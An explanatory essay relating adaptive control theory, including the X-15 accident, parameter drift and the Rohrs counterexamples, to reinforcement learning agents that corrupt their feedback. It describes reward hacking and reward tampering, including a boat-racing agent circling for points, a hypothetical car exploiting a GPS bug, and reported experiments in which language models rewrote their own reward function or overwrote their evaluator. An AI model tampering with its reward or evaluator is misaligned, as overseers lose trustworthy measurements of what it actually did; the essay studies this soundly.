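# What instability in adaptive control teaches about learning agents that corrupt their feedback

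## Learning from feedback, and what it means to corrupt it

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that studies controllers that change their own settings while they run. Engineers began working on it in the 1950s, largely for high-performance aircraft, whose flying conditions varied too widely for one fixed setting. Theorists later developed stability proofs, but some of the controllers still failed. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) explains several of these failures and describes their remedies.

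Reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from a numerical score, works in much the same way. The system acts, something measures the result, and the measurement changes how the system acts next. Such a system can also go wrong by corrupting the measurement. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, think control engineers already have tools for this problem.

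### A feedback loop and its parts

Cruise control shows all the parts of a feedback loop. The driver sets a target speed, say 100 km/h. The car is the plant, the engineers' word for the system they want to control. A sensor measures the speed. The controller subtracts the reading from the target and moves the throttle according to the difference. A hill is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the plant off target.

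*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) describes how the car loses some speed as it starts up the hill. It then recovers because the controller also adds up the error over time, so even a small shortfall opens the throttle further if it lasts. At the top, the car slightly overshoots its set speed. The controller does this without a map of the road, which is the main attraction of feedback. The book also warns that badly applied feedback can cause oscillation or runaway behaviour, and that feedback lets sensor noise into the system.

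The controller can be only as accurate as its sensor. Suppose the sensor calculates speed from the rotation of the wheels and an assumed tyre circumference, and wear has reduced the real circumference by 2%. The wheels now turn faster at any given speed, so the sensor reads high, and the controller holds the reading at 100 km/h while the car travels at 98. The measured error, which is the gap between the target and the reading, is zero, but the true error is 2 km/h. Improving the controller will not remove the true error, because the controller has only the reading to work from.

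### What an adaptive controller adds

An ordinary cruise controller contains fixed numbers, such as how far to open the throttle for each km/h of error. A number that suits an empty car will be too small when the car tows a caravan. An adaptive controller adjusts such numbers, called its parameters, while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to a 1957 definition by Drenick and Shahbender, in which an adaptive system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it.

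There are therefore two loops. The inner loop adjusts the throttle many times a second. The outer loop, usually slower, changes the rule the inner loop follows. To do this, it needs a standard of good performance. In the best-known design, the engineer supplies a reference model, which describes how the plant should respond. For the car, the model might specify that a 10 km/h gap closes smoothly in eight seconds. The outer loop compares the car's actual response with the model's and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference.

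In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) simulate a system similar to a single robot joint and cut its friction by a factor of 100 partway through the run. The controller's parameters change abruptly, and the system keeps following its reference signal. The simulation contains no disturbances, so it shows the method at its best.

### Stability, boundedness and convergence

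An engineer who calls such a system safe could mean several things. In the textbook sense, set out in Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, an equilibrium is stable if a system that starts near it stays near it. It is asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it over time. Åström and Murray also use "stable" in a more practical sense, to mean that bounded disturbances produce bounded errors, where a bounded signal is one that never goes beyond some finite limit. This can be a weak guarantee, because even a car that swings between 60 and 140 km/h forever has a bounded speed.

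The standard way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. If every step halves the error, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t/2$, then $V = x^2$ is a Lyapunov function because every step cuts it to a quarter of its previous value. Similarly, a marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction and gains none, so it cannot climb over the rim. We can prove this without calculating the marble's path. Finding a suitable function is difficult, and Vernade and colleagues note that no general method exists for doing so.

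In an adaptive system the function has to cover two errors at once. Reduced to its simplest form, it looks like this:

$$V = e^2 + (\theta - \theta^*)^2$$

Here $e$ is the tracking error, the gap between the plant and the reference model, $\theta$ is the parameter, and $\theta^*$ is its unknown ideal value. The designer chooses the adjustment rule so that $V$ falls at a rate proportional to $e^2$. Since $V$ never rises, neither $e$ nor the parameter error $\theta - \theta^*$ can grow without limit, and under the usual conditions $e$ goes to zero. Once $e$ is zero, $V$ stops falling and nothing pushes $\theta$ towards $\theta^*$, so the car may track its reference model perfectly with the wrong parameter.

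Annaswamy and Fradkov accordingly distinguish the performance error, which engineers can measure, from the parameter error, which they cannot. Vernade and colleagues likewise guarantee bounded signals and a tracking error that goes to zero, and add that the parameters need not converge. Their guarantee requires that some ideal setting of the controller would make the plant behave exactly like the reference model. It also requires the $e$ in the proof to be the real tracking error, which it is not with the worn tyres.

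### Reinforcement learning in the same terms

In reinforcement learning the controller goes by the name of policy, a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state of the world. After each action the learner, or agent, receives a number, the reward. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows its policy $\pi$:

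$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

(The Lyapunov function above is also written $V$.) The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of an immediate one. Learning means changing the policy's parameters to increase the value, and corresponds to the outer loop of an adaptive controller.

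Control usually means tracking a given target, whereas reinforcement learning means maximising a reward. Vernade and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. A control engineer would give each joint a path of angles to follow. A reinforcement learner is rewarded for running far or fast, without being told what running looks like. A tracking controller has nothing left to correct once its error reaches zero, but a maximiser continues as long as it can get a higher reward.

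Aiming for stability and aiming for low cost can lead to the same controller. For linear plants with quadratic costs, the lowest achievable future cost is itself a Lyapunov function, so the best controller is also stable. The two fields differ at least as much in what they accept as success. Control researchers typically want a mathematical certificate for the real-world system, while reinforcement learning researchers want good benchmark results. Such certificates would understandably appeal to people who worry about advanced AI.

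The correspondence carries over to language models. Take a model that learns to write software from automatic scores:

| Part of the loop | Cruise control | Language model learning to code |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The car | The software project |
| Controller or policy | The rule that sets the throttle | The model |
| Target | 100 km/h | Software that does what the user needs |
| Sensor | Wheel-speed sensor | Tests and grading program |
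| Outer loop | Parameter adjustment, if the controller is adaptive | Training updates to the model |

The analogy is imperfect in one respect. Unlike the driver, the user of the software generally cannot state the target exactly, so the tests have to stand in for the target as well as measure the result.

### The feedback channel, and two ways to get an undeserved reward

The feedback channel lies between what really happened and the number the learner receives. In the car it is one sensor and some wiring, but in a modern AI system it can include cameras, test suites, reward code, a second model that acts as grader, and human raters. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this channel the reward process. It includes the reward function that the designers implemented, the mechanism that collects that function's inputs,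 and any means by which users update the function. The paper distinguishes the observed reward, which this process produces, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind. The observed reward corresponds to the measured error in the car, and the intended reward to the true error.

Reward hacking is a broad term for obtaining high reward in a way the agent's designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the agent is often optimising the objective exactly as its designers specified it. In the standard example, from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, collecting a high score while losing every race. The score counter worked correctly, but its programmers had told it to count the wrong thing.

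Reward tampering is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent influences the feedback channel. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver and exploits it to appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. The reward rule, "be at the destination", may be sensible, but the agent has corrupted the connection between the car's real position and the position that the reward function receives.

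The example was hypothetical. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues thought that existing agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but that had changed by 2024. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment from that year in which Denison and co-authors trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to, though in fewer than 1% of runs.

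A fair test for telling the cases apart is whether the channel would have scored the same events the same way if the agent had left it alone. The boat's score passes, because anyone who circled the lagoon would have earned those points, but the GPS reading fails. Human raters are harder to classify. A model that writes confident nonsense and benefits from a rater's existing weakness for confidence has gamed the rater. If it gradually changes what the rater likes, it has started to tamper. In practice the two will often happen together. The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the channel. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning marks off one part of the world as "the reward function", so the designers have to specify which part it is and what the agent may do to it.

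Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves "reward hacking" for cases like the boat and lists tampering separately, but *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for a case of tampering. In its experiment, a model can overwrite its own evaluator so that the evaluator returns high scores whether or not the solution is correct. Researchers also use an older word, "wireheading", for various subsets of these behaviors.

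Tampering does not require foresight. An agent might stumble on the GPS bug by trial and error, and ordinary learning would then reinforce what it had done. The more worrying case is a channel-modelling agent, one that can predict how its actions will change its feedback channel and choose them accordingly. Formal models of such agents go back to 2011. A cruise controller is not such an agent, because it has no model of its own sensor and cannot use the throttle to change the tyres' circumference.

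### The claim in two versions

The strong version of the claim is that existing robustness theorems from control theory already cover reward tampering. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the aim of this work as keeping the signals in the loop bounded and the errors proportional to the size of the perturbation, which may be a disturbance, measurement noise or plant behaviour that the designer's model leaves out. The strong version treats a corrupted reward as one more perturbation. The disturbance in their equations is bounded and comes from outside the loop, so the claim depends on whether corruption that the learner causes can count as such a disturbance.

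The weak version of the claim is only that control theory offers useful tools and warnings. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) is a good example, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. The essay compares alignment to a flight to Mars, which succeeds because the spacecraft corrects its course on the way, not because someone computed a perfect launch angle. It presents control theory as a likely source of "important insights for alignment", then raises the question of what the sensors, the actuators and the target would be. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that "controllers are only as good as the feedback you send them".

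The essay also reverses the roles in the comparison with adaptive control, where the AI system is the controller and the reward is its measurement. In the essay, the AI system is the plant, and the developers, with their evaluations and retraining, are the controller. Both descriptions fit a real training run, and an agent that can reach the feedback channel is a problem in either, but a theorem about one loop does not automatically hold for the other.

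A developer who accepts the strong version can treat reward tampering as solved, but one who accepts only the weak version must still show, for each tool, that the assumptions hold for an agent that can act on its own feedback.

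## The first adaptive controllers and their stability proofs, 1958 to 1980

A rudder or elevator works by pushing against the air, so the same deflection has different effects at different speeds and altitudes. The X-15, a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968, was an extreme case. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that its dynamic pressure, roughly the pressure of the oncoming air, ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. The control surfaces did almost nothing at the top of a flight, then quickly became powerful again during the descent.

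This makes it hard to choose a controller's gain, the factor that converts an error into a movement of the control surface. A gain high enough for thin air can make the aircraft oscillate in thick air. Engineers could have the controller look up its gain in a table as speed and altitude changed, but this required reliable air data and a good aerodynamic model in advance. A controller that found its own gain was expected to need neither. Air Force studies in 1956 concluded that such a controller was feasible, and test flights on two jet aircraft followed.

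### The MIT rule

In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the adjustment method that engineers came to call the MIT rule. It is easiest to follow when only one number is unknown. Suppose the plant multiplies its input by an unknown positive gain $k_p$ and then responds with some lag, written $Z_p(s)$, where $s$ stands for taking the rate of change. The reference model has the same lag and a known gain $k_m$. The controller multiplies the command $r$ by an adjustable parameter $\theta$ before passing it to the plant:

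$$y = k_p Z_p(s)[\theta r], \qquad y_m = k_m Z_p(s)[r], \qquad e = y - y_m$$

The ideal setting is $\theta^* = k_m/k_p$, which the designer cannot calculate without knowing $k_p$. The MIT rule approaches this setting by gradient descent, moving $\theta$ in whichever direction reduces the squared error.

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\gamma\, e\, \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta}$$

If $\theta$ changes slowly, the derivative $\partial e/\partial\theta$ is $k_p Z_p(s)[r]$, which equals $(k_p/k_m)\,y_m$. The ratio $k_p/k_m$ is unknown but constant, so the designer can fold it into a single adaptation gain $g$, which sets the speed of learning:

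$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -g\, e\, y_m$$

So if the model's output is positive and the plant's output is higher, $\theta$ decreases. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that pattern recognition researchers were using much the same gradient method at the time.

The rule looks safe, since every step is downhill, but it can be unstable. Anderson's survey shows why with a constant command $R$. The model's output then settles at a constant proportional to $k_m R$. Putting this into the rule, with the constant of proportionality folded into $g$, gives an equation for $\theta$ alone, whose behaviour depends on the roots of

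$$s + g k_m k_p R^2 Z_p(s) = 0$$

A root with a positive real part means that $\theta$ runs away. If the plant responded instantly, $Z_p$ would be 1 and the only root would be negative, so the rule would always work. A more realistic plant has $Z_p = 1/(s^2 + as + b)$, with $a$ and $b$ positive, which turns the equation into a cubic:

$$s^3 + as^2 + bs + g k_m k_p R^2 = 0$$

This has a root with a positive real part whenever $g k_m k_p R^2$ exceeds $ab$. If $a$, $b$, $k_m$ and $k_p$ are all 1 and $g$ is 0.5, the system is stable with a command of $R = 1$, where $g k_m k_p R^2$ is 0.5, but unstable with a command of $R = 2$, where it is 2. The command is squared because it both drives the plant and scales the adjustment. An engineer could therefore test such a controller thoroughly on small commands and still lose the aircraft on a larger one.

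The cause is delay. The error at any moment depends on a slightly earlier value of $\theta$, so a fast learner keeps correcting a mistake it has already corrected, and overshoots.

### Averaging, and why slow learning is not enough

An obvious remedy is to make $g$ small. The plant's signals then rise and fall many times while $\theta$ hardly moves, which engineers call a separation of time scales. This also makes the analysis easier, because one can use a method called averaging: treat $\theta$ as frozen for a whole cycle of the input, work out the average push on it over that cycle, and let $\theta$ follow the average.

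For a constant command, a small enough $g$ does restore stability. For a sinusoidal command it may not, if the plant's lag differs from the model's. Suppose the command has amplitude $R$, the plant and the model scale it by $M_p$ and $M_m$ (on top of their gains), and their outputs are out of step by an angle $\varphi$. The average motion of $\theta$ is then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx -\frac{g}{2}\, k_m R^2 M_m \left(k_p M_p \cos\varphi \;\theta - k_m M_m\right)$$

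$\theta$ settles when $\varphi$ is less than 90 degrees, where $\cos\varphi$ is positive, and diverges beyond 90 degrees, where $\cos\varphi$ is negative. The gain $g$ multiplies the whole expression, so reducing $g$ delays the failure but does not prevent it. This is Anderson's second result, that with a mismatch of this kind some input frequencies cause instability at any gain, however small.

The mismatch may not look serious to the designer, because slow commands would not reveal it. If the model leaves out a second-order lag with a natural frequency of 10 radians per second, the plant's output lags the model's by exactly 90 degrees at that frequency and by more at higher ones.

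### The X-15 accident

The best-known failure of the period involved the MH-96, an adaptive controller built by Honeywell and carried on the X-15-3, one of the three X-15s. The MH-96 had a reference model, but it did not use the MIT rule, which adjusts the gain by gradient descent on the error. Instead, a device called the gain changer raised the gain until the control signal began to show a small, sustained oscillation, known as a limit cycle, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a set level. This was supposed to keep the gain just below the point of instability.

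The system worked well for years. It flew 65 times from December 1961, and NASA judged it better for flights out of the atmosphere than the fixed-gain systems on the other two aircraft. Pilots rated the two kinds about equally in most other phases of flight.

But the gain changer depended on a signal that was easy to spoil. Electrical noise and pilot activity could look like oscillation and drive the gain down. Slack in the mechanical linkages could hide the oscillation and leave the gain too high. Large commands could saturate the electronics, which also hid the oscillation and let the gain rise past the critical value. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. This is an early case of a loop's own activity corrupting the signal it adapts from, even though nothing in the system could model or intend the effect.

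On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call it the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Barshi, Statler and Orr give this timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, based on the accident board's report. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the aircraft began to drift in heading. Near the top of the climb, Adams took direct control of the reaction jets, the small rockets that turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for control surfaces. He reported that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", and then that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of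 the spin after three turns, into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

That final oscillation and its importance are well established. According to NASA's 1971 account, the same saturation problem recurred after the spin, with demands in one axis using up the control available in another, and the aircraft's motions continued until they exceeded its structural limits. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to loads from the oscillation and add that the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain.

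Barshi and colleagues, however, blame the start of the trouble on the untested experiment and on the failure of the aircraft's design and of ground control to alert the pilot. They list the MH-96 adaptive system only among the contributing factors. They think the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the system when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

The MH-96's contribution to the spin itself is less certain. It switched the reaction jets on and off according to its gains, so electrical noise that lowered the gains could also turn off the jets, and Barshi and colleagues describe the jets as intermittent early in the flight. The accident board had concentrated on what happened after Adams took direct control, but Barshi and colleagues used the same evidence to place the decisive events earlier.

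The control-theoretic re-analysis depends on more assumptions. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96. They modeled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, paused at about 15 degrees, spun and went into a limit cycle, much as the real one had. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

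The resemblance shows that such a fault could have produced much of the accident, but not that the fault occurred. The 80% figure is an assumption. The paper describes these conditions as ones that "may have led to the crash".

### Designing the rule from the proof

By then theorists had begun to look for a better adjustment rule than the MIT rule. During the 1960s Grayson, Parks, Monopoli and others chose a Lyapunov function first and derived the rule from it. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that, in hindsight, the MIT rule had used only part of such a function, because it reduced the tracking error but did not account for the parameter error.

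The unknown-gain problem shows the difference. Lavretsky (2024), in *Adaptive Control*, starts his treatment of model reference control with first-order systems, and the same choice keeps the algebra short here. Let the plant and the model be

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -ay + k_p\theta r, \qquad \frac{dy_m}{dt} = -ay_m + k_m r$$

with $a$ positive. Write $\phi = \theta - \theta^*$ for the parameter error. Subtracting one equation from the other, and using $k_p\theta^* = k_m$, gives

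$$\frac{de}{dt} = -ae + k_p\phi r$$

Now take the Lyapunov function from the introduction, with weights on its two squared errors:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \frac{k_p}{2g}\phi^2$$

Since $\theta^*$ is constant, $\phi$ changes at the same rate as $\theta$, so

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -ae^2 + k_p\phi\left(er + \frac{1}{g}\frac{d\theta}{dt}\right)$$

The first term can only reduce $V$. The second could do anything, because nobody knows $\phi$. But the designer is free to choose $d\theta/dt$, and the choice

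$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -g\,e\,r$$

makes the bracket zero whatever $\phi$ is. That leaves $dV/dt = -ae^2$.

Both errors therefore stay bounded, as before. Since $V$ never rises and cannot fall below zero, the total of $e^2$ over all time must be finite. If the command is bounded, $e$ cannot change arbitrarily fast, and Barbalat's lemma then implies that $e$ goes to zero. The proof places no limit on $g$ or on the size of the command. The new rule's formula differs from the MIT rule's only in having $r$ in place of $y_m$.

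It would be wrong to credit that symbol with too much. With a constant command, $r$ and $y_m$ both end up constant, so on the second-order plant above the new rule leads to the same kind of cubic and the same instability. The first-order plant made the proof possible. For the second-order plant the designer can use $ce + de/dt$ in place of $e$, with $c$ between 0 and $a$. Writing $K$ for $g k_p R^2$, the cubic becomes

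$$s^3 + as^2 + (b + K)s + cK = 0$$

which is stable if $a(b+K)$ exceeds $cK$. Since $c$ is less than $a$, that holds at any gain. The price is that the controller must know how fast the error is changing. Where it could measure only the output, theorists had to build substitutes from filtered signals, and general proofs for that case arrived only around 1980.

Dydek and colleagues later tested a controller derived from these rules in their simulated X-15. It calculates how much of the error comes from saturated control surfaces and adapts only to the rest, which addresses one of the MH-96's weaknesses. With the same 80% fault, the simulated aircraft completed its flight. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, concluded that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. That is far more than the simulation can support,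 because the design explicitly allows for lost control effectiveness and saturation, the main difficulties in the test, whereas the real flight also involved faulty instruments and an overloaded pilot. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), by the same three authors, more modestly presents the exercise as a set of "how and what if" scenarios.

### What the proofs took for granted

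The proofs of about 1980 covered linear plants of much greater complexity than the example, using only measurements of the input and output. They relied on the following assumptions:

- The designer knows the sign of the plant's gain, meaning whether a push on the control eventually moves the output up or down; with the wrong sign, each correction would make the error worse.
- The designer knows the relative degree, which is the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears directly, and which determines what filtering the adjustment rule needs.
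- The designer knows an upper limit on the plant's order, the number of internal variables needed to describe it, because this fixes how many parameters the controller must have.
- The plant's zeros are stable, which means that no internal motion can grow without limit while the output looks perfect.
- No disturbance acts on the plant, so every error comes from wrong parameters or from the fading effects of the starting conditions.

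The scalar proof relied on the first of these assumptions in taking $k_p$ to be positive, since otherwise $V$ would not be an energy-like quantity. It also assumed a constant $\theta^*$, which is odd for a field that began with aircraft whose characteristics changed by the second. The later history of adaptive control is largely about what happens when real plants violate these assumptions.

The scalar proof also needs an accurate measurement of $e$, because the unknown $\phi$ drops out only if the $e$ in the adjustment rule, which comes from the sensor, equals the true $e$ in the plant's equation. The list omits this assumption, presumably because it seemed too basic to mention.

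## Parameter drift and unmodeled dynamics, 1979 to 1985

No physical plant meets all the assumptions behind the proofs of about 1980. Within a few years, several groups had worked out how disturbances and unmodeled dynamics affect an adaptive loop, and their results started an argument about whether anyone should use adaptive control at all. *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) describes that generation of controllers as typically poor at handling unmodeled dynamics, noise, disturbances and plants that change over time.

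### A gain that grows while the error vanishes

The simplest example has one state $x$ and one adjustable gain $k$. Left alone, $x$ grows exponentially, and the controller has to hold it at zero by pushing back with a force $-kx$. Any $k$ above 1 is enough. The designer does not know that the threshold is 1, so the controller raises $k$ for as long as $x$ is not zero:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - kx + d, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = x^2$$

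Here $d$ is a disturbance. Without it the scheme is sound. Take any constant $k^*$ above 1 and use the Lyapunov function $V = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(k-k^*)^2$. Then $dV/dt = -(k^*-1)x^2$, so $x$ goes to zero and $k$ settles at a finite value. With the disturbance, a second term appears:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -(k^*-1)x^2 + xd$$

When $x$ is small compared with $d$, the second term can outweigh the first, and $V$ can rise. One might still expect a disturbance that dies away to do limited damage. But let $x(0) = 1$ and $k(0) = 5$, and suppose that the disturbance is

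$$d(t) = (1+t)^{-1/5}\left[5 - (1+t)^{-1/5} - 0.4(1+t)^{-6/5}\right]$$

The solution, which anyone can check by substitution, is

$$x(t) = (1+t)^{-2/5}, \qquad k(t) = 5(1+t)^{1/5}$$

With time in seconds, the numbers look like this:

| Time | Disturbance $d$ | State $x$ | Gain $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 1 | 5 |
| 31 seconds | 2.2 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 28 hours | 0.49 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 317 years | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 500 |

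The disturbance and the error both vanish, but the gain grows without limit, which is called parameter drift. An engineer watching only $x$ would conclude that the controller was steadily improving.

The rule raises $k$ whenever $x$ is not zero, and no gain can bring $x$ exactly to zero while a disturbance is present, so $k$ keeps rising. If the integral of $d^2$ over all time is finite, the equation for $dV/dt$ limits how large $V$, and therefore $k$, can become. In the example, $d$ fades so slowly that the integral is infinite.

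A faulty sensor has the same effect. Suppose there is no disturbance, but the sensor reads $y = x + b$, with a constant offset $b$, and the controller uses $y$ in place of $x$ throughout. The reading then obeys

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y - ky - b$$

which is the plant's equation again with $-b$ as the disturbance. The gain drifts upwards and the reading goes to zero, while the true state goes to $-b$. With worn tyres, the ordinary cruise controller of the introduction merely held the wrong speed. An adaptive controller with an offset sensor holds the wrong value too, and its gain never stops growing.

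### Where the drift ends

A huge gain is harmless on this idealised plant because every $k$ above 1 stabilises it. Real plants always contain some fast behaviour that the model leaves out, and this puts an upper limit on the values of $k$ that keep them stable.

Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic, then at the University of Illinois, analysed a case that needs only one extra element. In Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign*, the control signal passes through

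$$\frac{1 - ms}{1 + ms}$$

before it reaches the plant, where $m$ is a small time constant. For signals that are not too fast, this element acts like a delay of $2m$ seconds. If we add it to the example and hold $k$ fixed, the behaviour of the loop depends on the roots of

$$ms^2 + (1 - m - km)s + (k - 1) = 0$$

The loop is stable only if all the coefficients are positive, which means

$$1 < k < \frac{1}{m} - 1$$

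With $m = 0.05$ the upper limit is 19, and the drifting gain in the example reaches it after about 13 minutes. With $m = 0.01$ the limit is 99, which takes about five weeks to reach. By then the disturbance is down to 0.25 and the state to less than 0.003, so the measured error shows no sign of the coming instability. Once $k$ passes the limit, the loop starts to oscillate, which makes $x^2$ larger and raises $k$ faster. The gain cannot come back down because $x^2$ is never negative.

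A constant disturbance makes the timing easy to calculate. While $k$ changes slowly, $x$ stays close to $d/(k-1)$, so the gain follows

$$(k-1)^3 \approx (k_0-1)^3 + 3d^2t$$

where $k_0$ is its starting value. If $k_0 = 5$ and the limit is 19, a disturbance of 0.1 takes about 53 hours to bring the loop down. A disturbance of 0.01 takes a hundred times as long, or more than seven months.

The loop can fail without any disturbance. Ioannou and Kokotovic simulated a more unstable plant, for which a fixed gain works only between 4 and $1/m - 4$. With $m = 0.05$, an adaptation gain of 5 and an initial output of 1, the controller brought the output to zero. It failed when they raised only the initial output to 2.4, only $m$ to 0.07, or only the adaptation gain to 30. A larger transient or faster adaptation raises $k$ further before the output settles, and a larger $m$ lowers the upper limit.

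They also proved that when $m$ is small enough, the output goes to zero from any starting point within some region. The region shrinks as the adaptation gain rises, and it grows to cover every starting point as $m$ goes to zero. The global guarantee of 1980 is therefore the limiting case in which the neglected dynamics are infinitely fast.

That result applies to holding an output at zero. When the plant has to follow a changing command, they could guarantee only that the signals stay bounded and the error ends up small, and only after adding a correction, now known as leakage, to the adjustment rule. Even then they had to exclude large or fast commands such as square waves and random signals, which they called "the traditional favorites of the adaptive control literature". Their later article, *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984), distinguishes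 five ways in which neglected dynamics and bounded disturbances can destabilise an adaptive loop, starting with parameter drift.

### The Rohrs counterexamples

The argument arose from work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs (1982) examined four classes of continuous-time adaptive controller and three classes of discrete-time ones. He concluded that nobody could use any of them with confidence, "because instability will set in with a high probability". The journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), became the standard reference.

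Their plant looks easy to control:

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

The designer's model contains only the first factor, which responds with a time constant of one second. The neglected second factor is about 15 times faster and heavily damped, so it adds no resonance. The reference model is $3/(s+3)$. The controller computes its control signal as $k_r r + k_y y$, where $r$ is the command and $y$ the measured output, and adapts both gains using a rule derived from a stability proof. Without the neglected factor, the ideal gains would be $k_r = 1.5$ and $k_y = -1$. When that factor is included, a controller with fixed gains is stable only for $k_y$ between about $-17$ and $0.5$, which seems to leave a comfortable margin.

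Rohrs and colleagues traced the failures to what they called infinite-gain operators. The gain of an operator is the largest possible ratio between the size of its output and the size of its input, measured over a whole run. An adaptive controller multiplies the error $e$ by a measured signal $w$, then integrates the product to get the parameter. Suppose both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency:

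$$w = b + c\sin\omega_0 t, \qquad e = a\sin(\omega_0 t + \phi)$$

Their product has an average of $\tfrac{1}{2}ac\cos\phi$, and integrating a nonzero average gives a ramp:

$$\int_0^t we\,d\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\,ac\,t\cos\phi + \text{bounded terms}$$

A bounded error thus produces a parameter change that exceeds any limit if the run is long enough, so the gain from error to parameter is infinite. The gain from error to control signal is also infinite, because the controller multiplies the ramp by $w$ again and produces a sine wave of steadily growing amplitude.

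The stability proofs did not require a finite gain because they relied on the rest of the loop never lagging by more than 90 degrees at any frequency, a property called strict positive realness. The model's first-order plant satisfies this condition, but the real plant lags by 180 degrees at 16.1 radians per second.

This leads to instability by two routes. In the phase route, a sine wave enters at a frequency where the loop lags by 180 degrees. The correction then arrives with its sign reversed and reinforces the error, which the infinite-gain operator keeps amplifying until the loop becomes unstable. The drift route needs no special frequency. A persistent disturbance sustains the error, and the parameters ramp slowly until they leave the range in which the loop is stable.

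The arguments for the two routes were, as the paper admits, "somewhat heuristic", so simulations had to support them. These are the main runs:

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | None | No instability |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable within about 70 seconds, by the phase route |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | Output seems to settle; $k_y$ drifts for hundreds of seconds, then the loop fails |
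| 0 | 3 | Output seems to settle; $k_y$ drifts for longer still, then the loop fails |

In the first run, the system diverged while both gains were still well within the range that would be safe according to a linear analysis. In the fourth run, the output looked like that of a working controller with a small steady ripple.

The last run repeats the scalar example. The command is zero, so the measured error equals the measured output, and the rule lowers $k_y$ at a rate equal to the square of that output. A slow-drift calculation like the one above gives a crossing of $-17$ at about 800 seconds. The disturbance enters between the plant's output and the controller, so it can represent either a real displacement of the output or a sensor error. If it is a sensor error, then when $k_y$ crosses $-17$ the controller has reduced the measured output to less than 0.1 while holding the true output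 at about $-2.9$.

Rohrs and colleagues insist that the drift ends in instability "no matter how small" the disturbance, provided it lasts. They found that the time to failure varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, as expected from the cube formula. Reducing the disturbance by filtering therefore delays the failure but does not prevent it. By this rule, a constant disturbance of 0.003 instead of 3 would take about 25 years to cause instability.

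The inverse-square rule also casts doubt on some earlier numbers. The conference version, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths, including a constant one of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ on the same plant. By the rule, that constant disturbance would take some 25 million years to cause instability. The 1985 runs use disturbances about a hundred thousand to a million times larger, and their results agree with the theory.

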